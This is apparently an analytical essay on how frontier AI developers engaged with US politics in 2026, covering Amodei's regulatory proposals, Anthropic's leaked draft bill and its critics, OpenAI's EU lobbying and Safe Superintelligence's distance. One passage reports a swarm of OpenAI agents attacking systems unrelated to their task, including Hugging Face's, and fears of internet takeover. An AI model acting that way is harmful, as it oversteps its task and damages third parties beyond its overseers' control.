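Supporters of distance can point out that Anthropic had spent months telling officials how powerful its models were when they used a power against it that they had never used on any other AI model. But a silent company selling the same model to hundreds of millions of people would still have faced the Amazon report, though perhaps its readers would have been less nervous. Anthropic drew a different lesson, saying that government should be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law that is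 "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this order met none of those conditions. Officials can already stop a model without such a process, so a developer has some reason to ask for one.

### Amodei's three essays

On June 10, Amodei had described the law he wanted. Outside experts would test the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. He modelled the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, and wanted protection against political favouritism. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* noted that the ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

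The framework Amodei released with the essay covers only models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. The spending test could cover a company like Safe Superintelligence, which California's revenue test leaves out.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and asked the industry to slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside each laboratory, coordinating among companies in democracies, and then seeking agreements with authoritarian governments.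 Anthropic immediately committed to accepting the evaluators.

Competing developers that agree to slow down may break antitrust law, and Amodei accepted that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. A developer that wants a coordinated slowdown therefore cannot keep its distance from government.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) turned these ideas into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. According to VandeHei and Allen, Amodei suggested waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and letting the government block training as well as release. Anthropic had already delayed the start of training its next model by six weeks. Altman and Greg Brockman also published their own call for shared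 limits on November 30.

David Sacks repeated his charge of regulatory capture and said that the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use. The thresholds in the June framework would exempt nearly all of those models. A better objection might be that the thresholds can be lowered once a regulator exists. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported a "chilly reception outside Anthropic", which is true of the White House but overlooks OpenAI's support.

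Advocates of a full stop think Amodei asks for too little. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody knows how to make superhuman AI safe and that governments should agree by treaty to stop developing it. On that view, evaluators inside a laboratory can confirm that the laboratory follows its procedures, but the procedures do not work. Some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic also want to stop training new models, according to VandeHei and Allen.

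Amodei replies that a pause made little sense in 2023, when studying weak models to understand dangerous ones would have been like studying bacteria to understand human psychology. He argues that researchers can learn what goes wrong from today's models, so extra time would now be useful. He still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build AI first, AI has benefits, and he thinks safe AI is possible. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to think otherwise.

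He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but he expects serious danger within 6 to 12 months. With a wait of 60 to 90 days for each generation of models, it would take four to six generations to add up to one year. The waiting period alone cannot provide the time he wants, so the plan depends on officials being willing to block training for longer. The administration that would have to block it cancelled a signing ceremony over a milder measure.

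### Export controls on chips

Anthropic supports controls on selling advanced chips to China for reasons of safety and rivalry that are hard to separate. A country's supply of chips limits how much AI it can train. If American companies are well ahead, they can slow down to make their models safe without losing the lead to a government that Amodei fears would use AI for repression. An agreement to slow down is also easier to reach among a few developers than among many.

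A country trying to win a race would want the same policy. In June Amodei credited the controls with much of America's lead and asked for tighter ones, coordinated with allies. In July he also asked for limits on distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, which Chinese developers use to catch up. These measures would benefit Anthropic by holding back companies that compete with it. Its position is not purely self-serving, though, because it gave up sales to firms based in China.

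Amodei also wants the United States to seek safety agreements with China while "holding the line" on chips. Chinese officials could reasonably doubt an offer of cooperation from a country that is trying to keep them behind. The two policies have coexisted so far. In September, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei praised them. But a hotline requires much less trust than a limit on training.

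Anthropic faces a greater risk in American politics. Amodei tells officials that the country must stay ahead of China, and Trump gave the same reason for calling off the review order in May. Amodei argues that the lead gives the country room to slow down, but Trump cited it as a reason not to. Anthropic has helped make their shared premise respectable, though Trump probably didn't need Amodei to persuade him of it.

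### Lobbying and demonstration

The order of events in 2026 offers an unusually good chance to separate the effect of Anthropic's warnings from the effect of its models. Anthropic had lobbied in Washington since 2023, warning throughout about biological weapons and loss of control, yet policy moved in the opposite direction during the administration's first year. Then officials saw Mythos Preview, and within about a month they were reviving an idea they had mocked, while the Pentagon was still treating Anthropic as a security risk. New arguments from a company in that position are unlikely to have succeeded where three years of earlier ones had failed. *White House working group on AI* (Hardin, 2026) shows that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger rules, also credited the model for the change.

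In the autumn, Anthropic was lobbying harder than ever, and Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had backed the direction of Amodei's September essay, but eleven weeks after the essay Congress had passed no new law. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Trump dismissed the effort as a "conspiracy". Senator Mark Warner, a former technology executive, told ABC News that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment". A law may still pass, since *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats take control in January and their leaders want a bill, although Trump could veto it.

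Advocacy may have had a small effect on the terms the government accepted. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the September 29 accord as deliberately light-touch. The accord calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and Amodei had asked for embedded evaluators 17 days earlier. But Hassabis had proposed outside testing in July, and Amodei called the accord only "a start", whereas Sacks presented it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility.

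The separation is not perfect, because Anthropic decided how officials would first learn about Mythos Preview. It briefed them in April and limited access to a few dozen companies. If it had released the model widely and said nothing, officials might have discovered its abilities through a wave of attacks and turned to export controls in April instead of June. A company with a powerful model can influence how officials first learn about it even if it has never hired a lobbyist.

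## Private lobbying, and staying away altogether

In the summer of 2024, Dario Amodei spent several hours a day, for weeks, on California's SB 1047. By his account, he read the bill repeatedly, asked other AI companies what they disliked about it, wrote several alternative versions and took them to the bill's sponsors. He also tried to persuade the rest of the industry to soften its opposition, and thinks he almost succeeded. People following the bill at the time could see little of this beyond two letters from Anthropic. Amodei described the rest in a post on X on December 7, 2026, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 translated in full in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026).

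Such talks are hard to hold in public. A company that has told its investors a bill will ruin it cannot easily announce what changes would end its opposition, but its lobbyist can tell a senator privately. The senator can then offer a concession without campaigners calling it a sell-out, and withdraw it if it wins nothing. Amodei had concluded that the governor would almost certainly veto SB 1047 unless at least one large AI company became neutral. A company can become neutral by going quiet, without taking a side in front of its allies.

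Officials may prefer privacy too. After President Trump called Anthropic "woke", a Republican office that wanted help with an AI bill could more comfortably accept text from the company if nobody knew. But privacy also protects people who apply pressure. Amodei says one investor made mafia-style threats to get Anthropic to oppose SB 1047 outright.

In the same post, Amodei says that, through less visible work, the company later helped defeat federal attempts to override state laws, pushed for bills stronger than SB 53 in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and played a key part in the Illinois law that requires audits. Some of this may well be true, but the main source is Amodei, who has every reason to overestimate the company's role. A company that lobbies in private may gain influence without being able to prove it. Meta can manage without that proof, but a developer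 that asks the public to trust its motives needs it.

### Why law-abiding companies hide their politics

The public can trace gifts from a company's political action committee (PAC) more easily than its lobbying. *Corporate Political Power* (Shanor, McDonnell and Werner, 2021) used this difference to study firms' political activity, and found that they shifted from traceable methods to obscure ones as their reputations worsened. This makes it harder for the public to see the corporate political activity it would probably object to most. Firms shift partly because politicians refuse or return a disreputable donor's money when voters can see where it came from. In the 2020 campaign, every Democratic presidential candidate promised to turn down corporate PAC donations.

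This limits what public engagement can achieve for an unpopular company. Once lawmakers in one party see a developer as a liability, its public endorsement may hurt a bill, and they will accept only private help.

*Theoretical Light in Empirical Darkness* (Jia, Markus and Werner, 2023) sets out a theory of when law-abiding firms conceal their political activity. The work is theoretical because concealed activity leaves little data. It distinguishes organisational concealment, in which a think tank or another group carries the company's message, from informational concealment, in which the company manipulates what the public can find out. Microsoft's secret payments for the professors' newspaper advertisements were organisational concealment.

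*What Makes Companies Choose Dark Money?*, from Texas McCombs, presents a model in which companies hide their political activity more when hiding costs less, when a lawmaker's support is harder to win, and when they would receive most of an issue's benefit or bear most of its cost. A federal power to block frontier models would fall on a handful of companies, so the theory predicts that they will discuss it privately, whether they want the power stronger or weaker. The secrecy of a draft bill is therefore not evidence of bad intent, and only the bill's wording can show which way a company was pushing.

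### What happens when the secret comes out

Researchers have used share prices to measure what exposure costs a company. In an event study, they estimate how a share would normally have moved with the market over a few days and subtract that from its actual movement. If the market rises 1% and a share that usually keeps pace with it rises 1.5%, the "abnormal return" is half a percentage point.

Werner (2017), in *Investor Reaction to Covert Corporate Political Activity*, studied the share prices of companies whose donations to a nonprofit linked to the Republican Governors Association were revealed by mistake. The New York Times reported on 66 of these donors in 2014. On average their shares did better than expected, and the gains were larger for firms in heavily regulated industries. Investors apparently took the secret gifts as a sign of access to governors. But firms lost value if their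 shareholders had recently proposed a resolution asking for disclosure of political spending.

The same method gave the opposite result for a different leak. *Reexamining investor reaction to covert corporate political activity* (Minefee, McDonnell and Werner, 2021) studied a whistleblower's 2011 list of companies that sponsored the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that writes model bills for state legislators to introduce. According to Texas McCombs' *Companies Take Risks When Making Secret Political Contributions*, more than 59% of the 169 listed companies had negative returns, compared with the roughly half expected if the leak had not mattered. The average loss ranged from 0.06% to 2.66%, depending on the number of days counted.

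ALEC was already in trouble over its positions on gun laws and voter registration, while the governors' group was not. Losses were also larger at companies whose employees leaned liberal, probably because investors expected unrest among the staff. Companies with a good record of social responsibility lost less.

That record is less likely to protect a safety-focused developer than it was to protect ALEC's sponsors. The developer's staff and its allies in the safety movement chose the company partly for its politics, and they will take a secret more personally than a shareholder in General Mills would. A staff revolt at OpenAI had already helped push Greg Brockman to withdraw $25 million from Leading the Future. Anthropic had no public share price when its own secret came out on October 16, 2026, but its share sale five weeks later raised a record sum, so investors were evidently not much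 troubled.

### The leaked draft

The 37-page document that Politico published that day was headed "Privileged & Confidential", and a note in it gave September 29 as the date of the last edit. Rijo (2026) points out in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* that Anthropic's name appears nowhere in the document. The section for Congress's findings was empty, several penalties were blank, and the drafters had not settled on a title. One option was the Artificial Intelligence Evaluation, Governance, and Incident Safety (AEGIS) Act. Anthropic soon confirmed that the text was its own.

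The draft would put the Commerce Department in charge of frontier AI. Anyone who had trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, would count as a frontier developer. The largest developers would have to publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents within days, and have outside evaluators examine their models every 180 days. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), a developer could pay its own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the department.

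To stop a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the bill's threshold of $1 billion or 50 casualties, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. A first order would last 45 days. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

States would lose the power to make their own rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation. They would keep their laws on children, civil rights, privacy and consumer protection, and on how companies use AI.

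The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that Anthropic had described its framework in public four months earlier, while it was preparing to sell shares and Congress was negotiating a deal to trade preemption for online safety legislation. The draft followed that framework more closely on who would be covered than on what would happen to them.

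| Subject | Published framework, June | Leaked draft, October |
|---|---|---|
| Size of model | More than 10²⁵ operations | The same |
| Testing | Outside experts test for catastrophic risks | Evaluators register with the department but need no licence |
| Blocking | The government can block or reverse the release of a model that fails | The department must first convince a court that mass harm is imminent |
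| State laws | Preemption only for functions that a strong federal law takes over | Preemption of state rules on disclosure, reporting and evaluation, and of state power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

### The case against it

Critics compared the draft mainly with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. Both bills require outside evaluators, but Anthropic's would let evaluators certify themselves, with no standards or licences. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected them to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. That is a serious flaw because the company being audited chooses and pays its evaluator.

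The bill's rules for the court also favored developers. Hashim reports that judges would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, noted that judges would not be required to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. He also thought the bill would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model than under existing law, because state courts and legislatures could no longer suspend a model over catastrophic risk.

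The FRONTIER Act would also override state laws on frontier AI, so preemption alone did not set Anthropic apart. Preemption can make even a good federal law harmful on balance. In July, Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, had reached that conclusion about another federal proposal, the Great American AI Act, calling it the best framework so far but objecting that it displaced too much state law. Anthropic's draft would also bar the Commerce Department from ever setting standards for evaluators or defining what makes a model safe. Since states could not act either, only another act of Congress could tighten the rules, yet Amodei's main argument for early engagement is that Congress is slow.

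Hashim thought some provisions improved on the FRONTIER Act, particularly those on security at AI companies, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research, but that the draft's weaknesses easily outweighed them. He explained the draft as a company's attempt to protect itself from the government after a capricious administration had attacked it. That explanation fits the text better than the idea that the company wanted to burden start-ups.

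### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered within three days. He said that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's ideas in the form of a bill, that Anthropic had shown the draft to only a few of them, and that it did not contain everything the company hoped for. Mowshowitz (2026) responded point by point in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He accepted that a circulating draft is an opening offer, but thought this made the matter worse, since a company that opens with weak terms will presumably settle for weaker ones.

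Cimino softened his position on preemption. He said it should be "narrow, even scalpel-like", cited nuclear safety and medical devices as fields where federal rules displace state ones, and promised new wording that would leave states a role in setting standards for evaluators and ensuring that developers can shut down their models. He also said that some members of Congress would not vote for a bill unless it restrained regulation somewhere. That is probably true, and it is the best defence of including preemption at all. Mowshowitz replied that preemption was supposed to be offered in exchange for a very strong federal standard, and the draft did not contain one.

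Cimino compared the power to block a model with emergency powers over workplaces and chemicals, which also go through a court. Mowshowitz pointed out that the workplace law lets officials get a temporary order before the employer has heard about it. He likewise wanted the government to be able to stop an AI model first, with the developer challenging the decision quickly afterwards. He added that the department would struggle to prove its case in advance, because the government's only source of information inside the company might be an evaluator chosen by the developer.

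Cimino also said that the bill would not change the government's national security powers or export controls. If so, the court hearing would not have protected Anthropic from another order like the one that cut off Fable 5 in June. Officials who wanted to act quickly would use export controls again, without the legal process Anthropic had asked for after the June order.

Cimino said the risk thresholds came directly from California law. But SB 53 uses those numbers to define the risks that a developer must address in its safety plan, while the draft used them to decide when a court could stop a model. A high threshold in California means that a company can leave some dangers out of its plan. Under the draft, an attack that was about to cause $900 million of damage would not have justified an order. It is also hard to prove that a disaster is imminent when it depends on an unknown person deciding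 to misuse the model. Cimino agreed that it was probably time to revisit the thresholds.

### What Amodei had not read

Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, noted that being on the defensive over safety was new for Anthropic. Amodei did not give his own account until December 7. He said he had told his team to go ahead when the requests came in because he wanted to show the company was serious about its framework. He took responsibility for two mistakes, packaging the text to look like a whole bill and making its preemption language too broad.

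Amodei said he had not read the draft because it was a quick exercise, not a real attempt to pass a law. For a real attempt, he said, he would have read every word twice, as he did with SB 1047, and spent weeks talking to members of Congress. The explanation is believable, but the offices that received the text had 37 pages of legislative language from a leading AI company and no way of knowing that its chief executive had not read them.

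He also insisted that Anthropic argues for the same things in private as in public. That is hard to reconcile with his admission about preemption, because a draft that overrides more state law than the published framework differs from the public position, even if nobody intended it. He now says federal rules should mainly be a floor that states can build on, which is friendlier to the states than the framework was in June.

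Amodei did defend one part of the draft on its merits, and his argument deserves more attention than it got. He thinks officials with unlimited discretion to block models will often be laxer because nobody makes them work carefully, while officials who must justify their decisions to a judge become more rigorous. The June order against Fable 5, which officials soon reversed, is some evidence for this. The argument is strongest for routine approvals. In an emergency, an agency that doubts it can win in court may not bring the case, and the public would never hear of it. Mowshowitz's arrangement would keep judicial review and avoid most of that problem.

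Publicity improved the draft faster than private discussion had. Congressional offices had the text for some time before Politico reported on it, and Anthropic promised to rewrite it within three days of the report. Lawmakers might have fixed the preemption clause without the publicity, but those who dislike state regulation might have been glad to keep it and use Anthropic's name as political cover.

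Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company gains 10 units of influence from sharing a draft privately but loses 30 if the draft leaks. The company should share it only if the chance of a leak is below 25%. If each office that receives the draft has a 5% chance of leaking it, the combined chance is about 23% with five offices and 26% with six, so the company should stop at five. Now suppose the draft matches what the company says in public, so the company loses only 2 units if it leaks. The company can then tolerate an 83% chance of a leak, which lets it share the draft with up to 34 offices. Private lobbying is much safer for a company whose drafts match its public position, and matching them takes only an executive's reading time.

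### OpenAI in Brussels

OpenAI had a similar experience in Europe. In the spring of 2023, Sam Altman toured the world calling for AI regulation. That June, TIME published documents it had obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests, including a seven-page paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials in September 2022, during negotiations over the AI Act. The Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and OpenAI argued that a general-purpose model should not automatically count as one. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote of what was then its main language model.

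The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 gave makers of general-purpose models a shorter list of duties instead of treating the models as inherently high-risk. OpenAI's paper may have helped, but Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for looser rules, and the case for regulating risky uses more strictly than the underlying model had independent supporters. OpenAI said officials had asked for its views, and Anthropic said much the same three years later.

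Both companies asked in private for less than their public statements had led people to expect. When the requests became public mattered more than how they differed in substance. Europeans learned of OpenAI's paper nine months after officials received it, when the Parliament had already voted on its own version of the law. Anthropic's draft became public while critics could still change it, but only because someone leaked it. US freedom of information law does not cover Congress, so a company that lobbies Congress privately can expect its wording to stay hidden for good unless an insider leaks it.

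### A company with nothing to sell

Safe Superintelligence has avoided this kind of embarrassment because it has had nothing to leak. When Ilya Sutskever announced the company in June 2024, he told Bloomberg that its first product would be the safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* quotes him as saying the company would be "fully insulated" from competition and from the demands of a complicated product. He meant safe "like nuclear safety", not in the sense of content moderation. GZERO Media asked whether a system that deceived its users or repeated racial bias would count as safe.

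The plan has shielded Sutskever from pressure from customers but not from competitors. CNBC reported in June 2025 that Meta had tried to buy the company. When that failed, Meta recruited his co-founder and chief executive, Daniel Gross, and Sutskever took over as chief executive.

On July 27, 2026, Safe Superintelligence announced a long-term partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia. Nvidia, which has also invested in other AI laboratories, invested an undisclosed amount and will supply its newest systems, Vera Rubin, which will raise the company's computing power about tenfold. Sutskever said the company now had research worth scaling up. Nvidia agreed to the partnership after seeing some of that research, which hardly anyone outside the company had seen.

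Safe Superintelligence has no known lobbyists and has taken no known position on any AI bill. Its leaders may still talk to officials. A company that hires no outside lobbying firm need not register unless one of its own employees spends at least a fifth of their time on lobbying, so Sutskever could meet a senator every month without leaving a record. He has also taken a public position before, signing the 2023 statement on AI extinction risk while he was at OpenAI.

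His views have moved away from the original plan, and he told Patel in November 2025 that he now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually. He expected that as AI became visibly more powerful, governments and the public would want to act, and rival companies would start to cooperate on safety. The reaction to Claude Mythos Preview five months later fitted that prediction well, but it depended on a company that had a product and people in Washington to explain it.

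### What distance keeps and what it gives up

Safe Superintelligence has kept its attention on research, as it intended. Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI spent much of 2026 on court cases, draft bills, super PACs and investigations, while Sutskever apparently spent no time on such things. The company also has no partisan label, no record of broken promises for a regulator to pursue, and no donations to explain. If Sutskever announced that his research had frightened him, lawmakers could not easily dismiss the warning as part of a lobbying campaign.

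Staying away leaves Safe Superintelligence with no say in rules that will apply to it. Under Anthropic's draft, it would have become a frontier developer as soon as it started training a large enough model, with or without a product. Its larger rivals would have written that definition. If a future law works well for companies that test finished products but badly for a company that trains one system in private for years, nobody from Safe Superintelligence will have warned the drafters.

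It also gives up outside checks on its central claim. It has published no safety framework or risk report. The only outsider known to have examined its unpublished work is Nvidia, which sells it chips, owns part of it, and was presumably judging whether the research was promising, not whether it was safe. Sutskever's comparison with nuclear safety weakens his case, since people trust a nuclear power station largely because independent inspectors can shut it down.

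A technical breakthrough in AI safety may need political help to spread, though people who defend distance usually say it wouldn't. If Safe Superintelligence finds a way of making AI safe that also makes it more useful, other companies will copy it at once. If the method slows training or weakens models, competitors in a race will hesitate to adopt it unless the law requires them to. Sutskever would then have to seek a major AI law without any existing influence in Washington.

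Distance also works partly because other companies engage. Anthropic and others spent money opposing the moratorium on state AI laws, showed officials what frontier models could do, and drew the political attacks. Safe Superintelligence benefits from any good law that results. Olson would have called this free riding, and a small company can reasonably do it. If every safety-focused developer did the same, lawmakers would hear about frontier AI mostly from companies that want no rules.

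### Whether it can last

Tenfold more computing power makes it harder for Safe Superintelligence to stay out of politics. The machines need a data centre with electricity and local permission, at a time when voters are rejecting data centres. The company's chip supplier lobbies in Washington over chip exports, so Safe Superintelligence now has a stake in those policies whether or not it comments on them. Its investors have put in billions of dollars and may not wait indefinitely for a superintelligence.

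The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows how abruptly the arrangement could end. Safe Superintelligence has offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, so a similar ban on foreign nationals could bar much of its research staff from the system they had built. Anthropic already knew whom to call, but a company whose leaders had never dealt with the Commerce Department would have to make its first contact during the emergency.

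Staying out of politics is therefore easiest to defend before a company has anything dangerous, and that period may be ending for Safe Superintelligence. The company could prepare without losing much focus. It could let a few independent researchers examine the work that Nvidia has seen, and tell officials what it would do if a training run went wrong. Neither step would require lobbyists, donations or a position on any bill.
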